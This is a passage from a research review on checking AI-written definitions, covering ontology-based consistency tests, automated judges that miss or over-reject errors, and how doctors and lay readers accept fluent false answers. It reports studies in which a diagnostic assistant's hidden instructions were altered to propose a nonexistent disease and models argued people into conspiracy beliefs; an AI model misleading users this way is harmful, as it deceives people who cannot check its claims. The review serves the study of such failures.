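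A definition can be checked against an ontology as well as against passages of text. An ontology records how concepts relate to one another and can include logical rules, such as a rule that nothing belongs to two particular categories at once. A program can therefore test whether a new definition is consistent with what the ontology already contains.

Feng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions*, built such a test for two medical and biological ontologies. The Disease Ontology classifies diseases, and Uberon covers the anatomy of many animal species. Their workflow has five steps:

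1. A language model writes a definition from the term's name and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. A model extracts relations from the definition, such as that the headword is "part of" a certain structure.
3. A program looks up the name of each relation and entity in the ontology. If any name has no match, the model receives the error and writes a new definition, up to five times.
4. If every name has a match, a reasoner (a program that works out logical consequences) adds the relations to the ontology and looks for contradictions.
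5. If it finds one, a model revises the extracted relations, again up to five times.

Two measures summarise the failures. Let *N* be the number of definitions, *F* the number that fail the third step, *M* the number that pass it and go on to the reasoner, and *U* the number of those *M* that produce a contradiction.

Entity Error Rate (EER) = *F* / *N*

Logical Inconsistency Rate (LIR) = *U* / *M*

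A definition also fails the third step if the program cannot read any relation from it.

Feng and colleagues tested the workflow on terms that were new or newly defined in recent releases of the ontologies, and on 973 Uberon terms with especially strict rules. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from 2024, with and without extra training on existing entries.

| Test set | Extra training | EER before repair | EER after repair | LIR before logical repair | LIR after logical repair |
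|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease Ontology 2024 | No | 67.0% | 37.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Disease Ontology 2024 | Yes | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uberon 2025 | No | 42.0% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Uberon 2025 | Yes | 8.0% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Uberon, strict rules | No | 52.3% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Uberon, strict rules | Yes | 40.3% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

Repair greatly reduced the number of unmatched names. Contradictions were rare from the start, so most of the changes in LIR involve only one or two definitions. The largest change was a drop from 28 to 4 out of 950 definitions. The zeros for the Disease Ontology are weak evidence of accuracy, because only 26 of its 11,454 terms in the 2023 release had strict rules that a definition could break.

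A correct definition fails if it uses a name that the ontology lacks or if the model extracts a relation badly, so an EER of 67% does not mean that 67% of the definitions were false. A low EER is not evidence that the definitions are true, either. On the Uberon terms with strict rules, repair cut the EER for the model without extra training from 52.3% to 2.5%, but its similarity scores against the reference definitions hardly changed. The repaired definitions used names that the program could match, but these figures don't show that they were more accurate.

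To illustrate the workflow's purpose, Feng and colleagues use a definition that closely resembles its reference but replaces "sphenoid bone" with "pterygoid bone". A similarity score may barely drop. Looking up the names would catch the error only if the ontology had no entry for the pterygoid bone. But the pterygoid is a real structure, and a separate bone in many animals, so an ontology of animal anatomy could well include it. In that case, the reasoner would have to find a rule that the new relation breaks.

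The workflow also checks only the relations extracted from a definition, so it misses any error that the model fails to extract. Extraction was weak on Uberon. For terms with strict rules, fewer than half of the definitions yielded at least one relation that matched the ontology's own, even after extra training, though some of these mismatches may come from faults in the definitions rather than in the extraction. When the reasoner finds a contradiction, the last step changes the relations but not the text of the definition, so a lower LIR does not mean that the wording has improved.

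The reasoner may also miss some contradictions, because Feng and colleagues used ELK, a faster program that supports fewer kinds of logical rule than HermiT. They tried HermiT first, but it did not finish even with 400 gigabytes of memory.

Even a perfect reasoner would accept a false definition that breaks no rule, such as hepatitis defined as inflammation of the kidney. The kidney is a real organ that diseases can affect, so every name in the definition has a match. A statement elsewhere that hepatitis affects the liver would not contradict the definition, because a disease can affect two organs. In this workflow, the reasoner would not have that statement anyway, because the program removes a term's existing entry before it adds the new one.

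## Do automated judges accept fluent but wrong definitions?

Automated judges accept some fluent but wrong definitions. But in a direct test on more than 9,000 definitions, most judges rejected correct definitions far more often than they accepted wrong ones. Giving a judge a reference entry usually helps, although it may disregard an entry that conflicts with what it learned in training. The worry that judges reward style over truth comes mainly from tests of longer answers, and some of that evidence is now old.

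### Style, length and truth

Models can write well about things they get wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that examiners for Poland's National Board of Appeal praised the style and language of legal judgments written by models. Yet no model produced a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right law. An automated judge that responded mainly to style would accept such texts.

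In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether automated judges accept fluent but wrong answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 different ways. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and others had the language mistakes of an English learner. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, then repeatedly chose the better of two answers. Wu and Aji converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

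| Type of answer | Rating from GPT-4 | Rating from Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1482 | 1320 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1206 | 1182 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 771 | 904 |

Both judges ranked the full-length correct answer first, so errors did lower an answer's rating. But they rated answers with several minor errors above short correct ones, and answers with major errors above ungrammatical correct ones. GPT-4's ratings in the last two rows differ by 90 points, so under the Elo formula it would choose the answer with major errors about 63% of the time.

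The judges' instructions partly explain this result, because the criteria included level of detail as well as accuracy. GPT-4 judged factual accuracy better when Wu and Aji asked it to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Definitions are often short and can be complete in a dozen words, so a judge that also considers detail may undervalue a correct one.

Length seems to influence newer judges less. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human votes for the better one. The correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every model. An older study, *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), also found no clear preference for long passages when every passage contained a true answer. GPT chose the longer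 passage 52% of the time on one set of questions and 40% on another.

The near-zero correlations are surprising, however. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a program using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, could predict 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with 79–85% of those votes when there was a clear winner, so their verdicts should also have correlated somewhat with length, unless the program relied mostly on other surface features. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of instructions and warn against concluding that the bias has disappeared.

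The human votes and scores used to test judges can also favor the worse answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test item whose official scores were 2 for a correct "no" and 4 for a jumble of unrelated questions. A judge that preferred the jumble would be counted as accurate on that item.

JudgeBench is more informative here because its labels are about objective correctness. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each chose the correct answer in 96% of its 350 pairs, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. Some judges also favoured an answer because of its position. Consistent verdicts are poor evidence that a judge is right, since Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when it repeated the test but had the strongest position bias of all 21 models.

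Choosing between two answers may be easier than deciding whether a single text is correct, particularly if the error is small. Chen and colleagues made small edits to scientific claims, such as changing "may work in one river basin" to "works in all river basins" in a claim about a method. Three people confirmed which edits made a claim overstate its evidence. Seven mostly small models graded the claims, and the researchers set each model's pass mark so that changes in format, tone or word order rarely affected its verdict.

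On average, the seven judges changed their verdict for only 32% of the edits that changed the meaning. The average was 38% when the edit removed a condition and 21% when it removed a cautious word such as "may". The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56% of the edits that changed the meaning. The judges were assessing claims against evidence, not definitions, but many definitions also depend on a condition, so the result suggests that a judge could miss its removal.

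### A direct test on definitions

Ejaz and colleagues tested judges on 4,618 definitions from the ISO vocabulary of software engineering, each in a correct and a falsified version. A program made the falsified versions using the methods described earlier. It deleted a phrase from 2,678 definitions and changed words in the other 1,940, where no deletion was suitable. The researchers left out another 763 definitions, many of them very short, because neither method suited them.

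Five models judged the definitions closed-book. GPT-5.2 judged them twice, with and without extended reasoning. Opus 4.6 also used reasoning, and the other three did not.

| Judge | Correct definitions accepted | Falsified definitions rejected | Deletions rejected | Word changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 63.0% | 48.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 91.6% | 98.3% |
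| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 93.9% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 89.6% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 94.4% | 98.7% |

Every judge except Opus rejected most of the correct definitions. Ejaz and colleagues had expected the models to recognise correct definitions, which were probably in their training data, and to miss subtle errors.

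The high detection rates are therefore weak evidence of skill. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had the highest detection rate and the lowest acceptance rate, so it was mostly rejecting definitions whether or not they were correct. It accepted only 16.3% of the correct definitions, so it cannot have judged both versions of a definition correctly more often than that. Opus judged both versions correctly for between 38% and 63% of the definitions.

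This also explains an apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues, whose judges detected only 38% of removed conditions. They counted a removal as detected only if the judge's verdict changed, whereas a judge in the ISO test could get credit for rejecting a shortened definition even if it had also rejected the original.

Suppose an editor has 1,000 definitions, of which 100 are wrong, and the judges perform as they did in this test. GPT-5.2 without reasoning would reject 96 of the wrong definitions but also about 750 correct ones, so nearly nine in ten of its rejections would be mistaken. Opus would reject about 230 correct definitions and accept 37 wrong ones. The better choice depends on whether the editor has time to recheck the rejected definitions.

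### Reasons and missing phrases

Ejaz and colleagues also read 200 explanations from each of the six runs. In five of the runs, between 86% and 98% of the explanations for rejecting a correct definition were faulty, for example because the judge misread the text or invented a requirement. In the sixth, GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 62% of the criticisms were accurate but stricter than the standard required.

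By contrast, in 62% of the sampled cases where Opus accepted a falsified definition, its explanation touched on the problem but treated it as acceptable.

Opus and GPT-5.2 with reasoning both accepted a falsified definition of "standby redundancy". The standard defines the term as having spare elements that stay inactive until "a failure occurs in a primary element", but the falsified version ended at "a failure occurs". In its explanation, GPT-5.2 described the spare as taking over when the primary element failed. It had supplied the missing phrase from its own knowledge and then marked the incomplete definition as correct.

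Opus did the same with "demand paging", a technique that moves data from auxiliary storage to main storage only when a program needs it. The falsified version left out the destination, but Opus's explanation mentioned main memory.

An automated judge that already knows a term can be worse at telling whether a definition is complete, because it can fill in the gaps itself. A well-informed person might do the same, but definitions are mostly for people who do not know the term and cannot supply what is missing.

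Ejaz and colleagues found 78 falsified definitions that both reasoning judges accepted and at least one other judge rejected. They take these cases as a sign that reasoning can do harm. This is weak evidence because the other judges rejected most definitions, correct or not. Reasoning also doubled GPT-5.2's acceptance rate while barely changing its detection rate.

### Problems with the test

The prompt printed in the paper is "Is this technical definition correct?", followed by the definition but not the term. If the judges received nothing else, they had to guess the term. Without the headword "hyperparameter", a judge could reasonably reject a definition that begins "variable used to define the structure of a neural network". One of the faults Ejaz and colleagues looked for in the explanations was reasoning about the wrong concept, which would be an easy mistake without the term.

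A missing headword would also help explain why the judges detected word changes more easily than deletions. Even when the new words are related to the old ones, the result can make little sense as a definition of anything, as with "logical structure of the relation". A text with a phrase deleted usually still makes sense. The high detection rates for word changes may therefore not apply to errors like the swapped Moon and Earth, where the result is a good definition of a lunar eclipse.

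Not every deletion makes a definition false. The program's safeguards checked grammar and plausibility, but not whether the shortened text was wrong. For "conversational", the program removed "between the user and the system" from a description of interaction that resembles human dialogue. Ejaz and colleagues argue that the interaction could now be between two systems, but many readers would probably accept the shorter version.

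All six runs accepted the same 69 falsified definitions, 62 of which were deletions. Most of the judges rejected nearly everything else, so their agreement suggests that at least some of these definitions were still adequate. If so, Opus's 48.4% detection rate for deletions is too low, because it counts some reasonable acceptances as errors.

The word changes are a cleaner test, and Opus accepted about one in six of the definitions falsified this way. The other judges accepted 1% to 5%, but only by rejecting most correct definitions too. The test used a single prompt and the headword was uncertain, so it is good evidence that closed-book judges can be unreliable, but not that they are generally too strict.

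Closed-book judges were too lenient in a test where they did see the question. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge answers to questions that included mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Every model marked too many answers as correct, by an average of 11 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. The models and tasks differed from those in the ISO test, so the missing headword is only one possible reason for the contrast.

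Lin and colleagues also found that a model's ability to answer a question was only weakly related to its ability to judge someone else's answer to it. When they controlled for whether the answer was correct, the correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 comparisons. A model that can define a word correctly may therefore accept a wrong definition of it.

To strengthen the link, they had each judge answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference, which raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. On the multiple-choice questions, however, this improved the verdicts only for judges that could answer more than about half the questions themselves. A similar approach might work for common English words, but it would be risky for the Chinese neologisms described earlier, because the smaller models could not define most of them and a judge that starts from a wrong definition may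 reject the right one.

### When the reference conflicts with what the judge knows

Giving the judge a published reference entry avoids this problem if the judge follows it. The Japanese dictionary test showed that a strong model with a reference and a clear rubric can rank definitions much as a person would. But in that test, the reference and the judge's own knowledge probably agreed most of the time.

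Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, examined what happens when a judge's own answer disagrees with the reference answer. They took questions from four collections and replaced each reference answer with a false one, either plausible or random. If the original answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, for example, a plausible replacement was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random replacement was any name from the same collection, such as Joyce John II. They kept only replacements that conflicted with the judges' own answers.

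They then wrote one sentence that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The judge had to accept whichever sentence matched the reference it had been given, even if that reference was false. Half the sentences matched, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. The table shows results for SciQ, a collection of science questions. Each pair of figures gives accuracy with the original reference, then with the replacement.

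| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, no reasoning | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |

With random replacements, GPT-4o did no better than a judge that rejected everything. The most common mistake was rejecting a sentence that matched the supplied reference. Llama's score was well below 50%, so it must also have accepted at least 28% of the sentences that contradicted the reference.

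Accuracy hardly changed when Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, so these were not general failures to follow instructions. The drop in accuracy was also smaller for facts that change quickly, probably because the models had weaker knowledge of them. If so, a judge might follow the reference for a new slang word but not for an unusual sense of a familiar one.

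Better prompts helped only partly. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 49 to 34 percentage points for random replacements. Asking it to reason step by step increased that drop to 66 points but slightly reduced the drop for plausible replacements. GPT-5 had almost no problem with either kind of replacement, so not all strong models share this weakness. However, the test used short factual answers, and definitions give a judge more to disagree with.

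A judge that disregards the reference does the most harm when the reference sets the meaning, as in a contract or technical standard. It might reject a correct definition of "Trademarks" in the distribution agreement because the word normally means something broader. It might also reject "the skin of a nutmeg" as a definition of the Indonesian *usai*, even when given the new dictionary entry, because the word usually means "finished".

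A judge can also follow the reference too closely. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used a language model to compare answers to Korean legal questions with official answers. The model agreed with human evaluators 88% of the time. When the official answer was short, it tended to reject answers that gave more detail. It also accepted vague answers that left out essential details, such as the name of the responsible ministry. A judge that made the same errors when checking definitions would penalise true additions and accept some definitions that are too broad.

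### Can a judge correct a bad reference?

Facts a judge learned in training can help it catch errors in the reference. For example, a judge that had learned the wavelengths of blue light could reject a definition of bixonimania copied from the hoax preprint. But to get a perfect score in the test by Lee and colleagues, a judge had to accept false answers that matched false references. GPT-5 scored nearly perfectly, so it would probably accept a wrong definition if the reference entry contained the same mistake.

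*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) gives an example in which it seems sensible for a judge to disregard the reference answer. The question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". A model had read a deliberately false passage and repeated its advice, which included sanding down the decayed tooth and applying motor oil. The judge, GPT-4o, marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous.

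Sun and colleagues count this as a failure, since the answer did say that home treatment was possible. That is right if the judge only has to compare the answer with the reference. But a person checking definitions would usually want to catch a false addition to a correct answer, as GPT-4o did. The instructions have to make clear whether the judge should check that the answer matches the reference or that it is true.

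In a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with people at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People agreed with each other at 0.90. The sample is small, but some of the disagreements were cases like the toothache, where GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge.

However, a judge cannot be relied on to correct a bad reference. Sun and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions with a passage and told it to ignore the passage and use only its own knowledge. It scored 89% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 72% when the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 34% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. When they told it to use only the passage, it made the opposite mistake of using its own knowledge, and its accuracy fell by about 31 points if the passage was absurd.

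These figures come from answering questions rather than judging definitions, so they may not carry over. But published dictionaries and encyclopedias are more likely to contain plausible errors than absurd ones. If GPT-5.2 behaves similarly as a judge, it is most likely to follow a bad reference when the error would also be hard for an editor to spot.

### Definitions written by other models

Earlier studies reviewed by Lee and colleagues found that some judges also favour their own output or that of closely related models. This could help wrong definitions pass if the judge and the model that wrote them share tendencies or errors.

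Tomaszewska, Czerski and colleagues (2025), in *NEON*, found a preference of this kind in a test on Polish neologisms. Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 defined 81 words that the University of Warsaw's Language Observatory had registered in 2024. GPT-4o then compared each definition with the Observatory's and marked it correct or incorrect. In a separate task, GPT-4o chose the better of the two definitions without being told which one a person had written.

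| Model and information supplied | Marked correct | Preferred to the human definition | Human definition preferred | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, word only | 22 of 81 | 20 | 60 | 1 |
| Llama, five examples of use | 71 of 81 | 46 | 30 | 5 |
| DeepSeek, word only | 35 of 81 | 30 | 47 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, five examples of use | 78 of 81 | 49 | 23 | 9 |

Three people repeated both tasks for the definitions written with five examples. All three preferred the models' definitions less often than GPT-4o did. Their correctness judgments were much closer to GPT-4o's, although two people were somewhat stricter and one was more lenient.

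GPT-4o had written none of the definitions, so this was not self-preference in the narrow sense, but it may have favored a style that language models share. The comparison also gave the models an advantage, because GPT-4o received the same five examples that they had used. A definition written to fit those examples could look better than a lexicographer's definition, which was written to cover the word's wider use. The instructions let GPT-4o consider style and conciseness, so its preference for a model's definition did not mean that the human one was wrong.

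The results without examples are the most relevant to fluent but wrong definitions, because the models often had to guess. GPT-4o marked 59 of Llama's 81 definitions and 46 of DeepSeek's as incorrect, and it usually preferred the human definition. No one checked these verdicts by hand, so some wrong guesses may still have passed. But GPT-4o tended to prefer the models' definitions only when it also judged most of them correct. This preference is therefore a reason to distrust its choice between two good definitions, but weak evidence that it would accept a false one when given the reference.

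## Do human readers and experts notice the errors?

People miss many errors in generated definitions. Experts judge terms from their own field better than newcomers do, but most people who ask for a definition are new to the subject. Readers also tend to trust long or friendly answers more, even when they are no more accurate. Checking a claim elsewhere helps, but many readers don't do it.

### Why a definition is hard to check

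Someone who asks what a word means usually lacks the knowledge to judge the answer. A reader who does not know that the Moon blocks the Sun in a solar eclipse has no reason to prefer the correct definition to one that swaps the Moon and the Earth. Reading more carefully does not help, because the wrong definition is internally consistent.

The reader may also have the sentence where the word appeared as evidence. Substituting the definition for the word can expose a wrong sense. For example, "give an order to" does not fit "truffles command a high price". But "we watched the solar eclipse from the beach" makes sense with either definition of an eclipse. A definition that is too broad usually also fits the sentence. To find the error, the reader has to think of a counterexample, such as a transit of Venus, which requires some knowledge of astronomy.

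*Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, notes that specialist vocabulary and coherent logic make clinical errors look plausible, and that non-experts often miss subtle flaws. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) gives the example of a model explaining that congestive heart failure "is primarily caused by lung infections". A lung infection can make existing heart failure worse, so a patient who knows of such a case might think it confirms the explanation.

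Few users seem to check what chatbots tell them. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed the advice. People were less likely to check or follow information from chatbots than from search engines, health websites, forums and social media. The sample of chatbot users is small, and the survey did not ask about definitions. People may check definitions even less often, since a wrong definition seems less risky than wrong medical advice.

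### Experts who knew the subject, and experts who didn't

The most direct evidence about experts comes from a test of DRAGON-AI, a program that drafts new entries for ontologies. Given a new term such as "hydroxyprolinuria", the program finds similar entries in the ontology and passes them to a language model as examples (Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2023, *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)*). One of these might be "cystathioninuria", defined as "excretion of excessive amounts of cystathionine in the urine". The model then writes a definition on the same pattern.

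Toro and colleagues tested three now outdated models from 2023 on recent terms from nine ontologies covering subjects such as cells, diseases and food. Editors had added most of the terms after the training data for the two GPT models ended, so those models were unlikely to have memorised the official definitions.

Ontology editors and curators then scored the models' definitions alongside the published ones, without knowing which were which. At least two people scored each ontology's definitions. They rated biological accuracy, consistency with the ontology's other definitions and its style guide, and overall usefulness from 1 to 5, where 3 meant acceptable.

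| Author of the definition | Accuracy | Consistency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human curators | 4.33 | 4.13 | 4.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.06 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| GPT-4 | 3.97 | 3.69 | 3.57 |
| Nous-Hermes 13B | 3.78 | 3.57 | 3.39 |

The human definitions scored highest on every criterion. Their lead over each model was statistically significant, but the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was not. GPT-3.5's definitions scored 0.27 points below the human ones on accuracy but 0.44 below overall, so the evaluators probably marked them down partly for faults other than factual errors.

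The evaluators largely agreed. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when scores match perfectly, was 0.80 for accuracy, 0.74 for consistency and 0.77 overall. This does not prove that they were right, since two people can overlook the same error.

The evaluators could also rate their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. When they were least confident, they scored the generated and human definitions about the same. The gap in favour of the human definitions grew with confidence (correlation 0.973). Toro and colleagues call this the "gaslighting effect", because several evaluators said they felt the AI was gaslighting them.

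The correlation seems to come from only five averages, one for each confidence level, so it does not show that confidence predicts individual judgments almost perfectly. Someone unsure about a term may also give every definition a middling score, which would shrink the gap even if they suspected an error. Confident evaluators may sometimes have recognised the published definition, since they worked on such ontologies themselves.

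Confidence also differs from expertise, although the published version of DRAGON-AI, which gives the number of evaluators as 24, describes the result in terms of experience. Despite these reservations, the pattern suggests that a professional editor can be poor at checking terms outside their own area. *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research*, a review of later work, describes systems in which models draft entries and experts verify and refine them. How well this protects against errors depends on whether each entry is checked by someone who knows its subject.

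The test compared average scores and included no planted errors, so it did not measure how many false definitions the evaluators caught. It also does not show whether confident experts would notice a missing phrase or fill it in from their own knowledge, as the automated judges of software definitions did.

### A disease that does not exist

In *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis* (2026), Bastien Le Guellec of Lille University Hospital in France and colleagues tested how doctors would react to an invented disease, "neurocadmiumatosis". They changed the hidden instructions of an AI diagnostic assistant so that it named this disease as the most likely diagnosis. Then 41 doctors, some at medical institutions and others online, used the assistant to interpret brain scans.

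Eighteen of the 41 doctors (44%) added neurocadmiumatosis to their own list of possible diagnoses, according to *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？* (山下 [Yamashita], 2026), an article on the Japanese news site ITmedia. The headline gives 44% as the share of residents (doctors still in specialist training), but the figure covers all participants.

Among doctors with six months or less of training in neuroradiology (the reading of scans of the brain and nervous system), 18 of 26 (69%) listed the invented disease. None of the 15 doctors with more training did.

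Newcomers to a specialty often meet real diseases they have never heard of, so they have little reason to suspect an unfamiliar name. A more experienced doctor can reasonably wonder why they have never come across it. The name also suggests a meaning, because cadmium is a toxic metal and "neuro-" refers to the nerves. A reader could work out a plausible definition without the assistant's help, much as language models do with invented terms.

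Of the 18 doctors who listed neurocadmiumatosis, 15 still ranked the correct diagnosis first and put the invented disease second or third. Their median confidence in it was 37%, compared with 80% for the diagnosis they ranked first. The assistant also raised the doctors' overall diagnostic accuracy from 52% to 61%, and those who accepted the invented disease improved as much as those who rejected it. Still, even low confidence in a disease that does not exist could lead a doctor to order pointless tests.

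The study had only one invented disease and few participants. None of the 15 doctors accepted the diagnosis, but the true acceptance rate among people with that much training could still be as high as about 20%. The doctors also assessed a diagnosis instead of a definition. De Schryver's Brazilian professors, by contrast, at first overlooked an invented verb in their own language.

### Long explanations and confident wording

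Most readers have no such training, and they tend to judge an explanation partly by its form. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people in the United States a series of questions, each with a language model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the model was right.

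To measure how well people separated right answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues compared every correct answer with every incorrect one. If *cᵢ* is a reader's confidence in correct answer *i*, *dⱼ* the same reader's confidence in incorrect answer *j*, and there are *m* correct and *n* incorrect answers, then

AUC = (1/*mn*) ∑ᵢ ∑ⱼ *I*(*cᵢ* > *dⱼ*)

where *I* is 1 if the reader was more confident in the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. With the models' ordinary explanations, readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' own internal probabilities, which the readers could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore had useful information about their likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

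In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed (sure, somewhat sure or not sure). Readers trusted long explanations (a median of 115 words with GPT-3.5) more than short ones (a median of 34), and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the extra words did not help readers detect errors. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, which was not a reliable difference. Both figures may be low because the stated confidence did not depend on the model's actual confidence.

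The readers also had little knowledge of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, theirs was right in 33% of cases and the model's in 39%.

These models are old, and Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the results do not show how often people are misled in ordinary use. The effect of length is still a concern for definitions, because adding true but minor facts to a wrong definition might make it more convincing. It can also raise the share of supported claims when a checker splits the text into separate claims.

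### A friendly chatbot with false advice

Conversational style can have a similar effect. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran an experiment with 477 adults who believed they were testing a new AI health assistant. The assistant actually followed a script that contained false claims. One was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

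Half of the experiment's conditions used a more conversational version of the assistant. It greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, according to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian newspaper report. Participants trusted this version more. They were also less inclined to see it as mechanical and incapable of human judgment, which was linked to their greater trust, but they did not think it more accurate or objective.

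People may not discount false explanations that a model argues for at length. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory in conversations with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could shift average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. However, arguments against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief. Definitions rarely come with such sustained persuasion, so this is only indirect evidence about how readers respond to wrong ones.

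False details can also affect what people remember. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, reports an experiment in which an AI added slight misinformation to conversations. Users formed more false memories and remembered less of the correct information. Some prior knowledge of a subject may therefore not fully protect readers who miss an error.

### What helps readers detect errors

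Wording that accurately conveys uncertainty helps readers to some extent. Steyvers and colleagues looked at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when it was low, and found that readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The readers did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately themselves, because recognising a doubtful answer did not give them the knowledge to correct it. A warning could help more in everyday use, where a reader who doubts a definition can look the word up.

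General warnings seem much weaker. Liao and Sundar gave some participants no way to verify the assistant's claims and others a cue that they could not act on. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning of possible errors, and Век describes it as a button that did not work, but both report that it made little difference. A third group had to click a button to check the information before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to check. Only people who checked found the information less credible.

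Of the 122 participants who had a choice, 61 checked. They could do so by pressing a button on the screen, without searching for a source, so people using an ordinary chatbot may well check less often. Those who chose to check may have been more sceptical from the start, so the group that had to check is better evidence that checking itself lowers trust in false claims.

But the assistant gave false information in every condition, so the experiment cannot show whether checking made people better judges or just more suspicious. More suspicious people might also reject correct definitions. The benefit of checking also depends on the source they consult, since a hoax such as the bixonimania preprint can seem to confirm a false definition.

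Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the effect of a model's arguments for a conspiracy theory. Telling the model to give only accurate information also made those arguments much less effective, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy. Such instructions and refusals are less useful when the model has no sign that a definition is wrong, and a correction can only help if someone notices the error.

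Training readers to spot errors has had mixed results. The University of Oulu's *Research: AI chatbot shows promise in combating health misinformation* describes Forty, a chatbot that prepares people to resist false health claims. In a test with 65 participants, it increased their resistance more than reading educational material or writing essays did. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with an AI made people believe less misinformation but did not give them a lasting ability to recognise it. Neither result concerns definitions. Spotting a wrong definition often requires a specific fact about the word being defined, which general training in scepticism cannot supply.

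## Is Wikipedia reliable enough to be the standard?

Wikipedia is accurate enough to expose many wrong definitions of well-known terms, so a definition that contradicts it is usually suspect. It is much less useful when it doesn't mention a claim, since the claim may still be true. Scores also depend on which language, version and part of Wikipedia the evaluator uses.

Evaluators have good practical reasons for choosing Wikipedia. It is free to download, it covers far more subjects than a printed encyclopedia, and volunteers often update it within hours of an event. Its policies also require that readers be able to check its statements against reliable sources. Health science journals also cite it, mostly for descriptions or definitions, according to *Situating Wikipedia as a health information resource in various contexts* (Smith, 2020), a review of 89 studies.

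### Accuracy

The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy, *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, dates from 2005. The journal Nature sent experts 50 pairs of science articles, each with one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopædia Britannica, without telling them which was which. The 42 usable reviews listed 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per article) and 123 in Britannica (about three). Reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, such as misinterpretations of important concepts.

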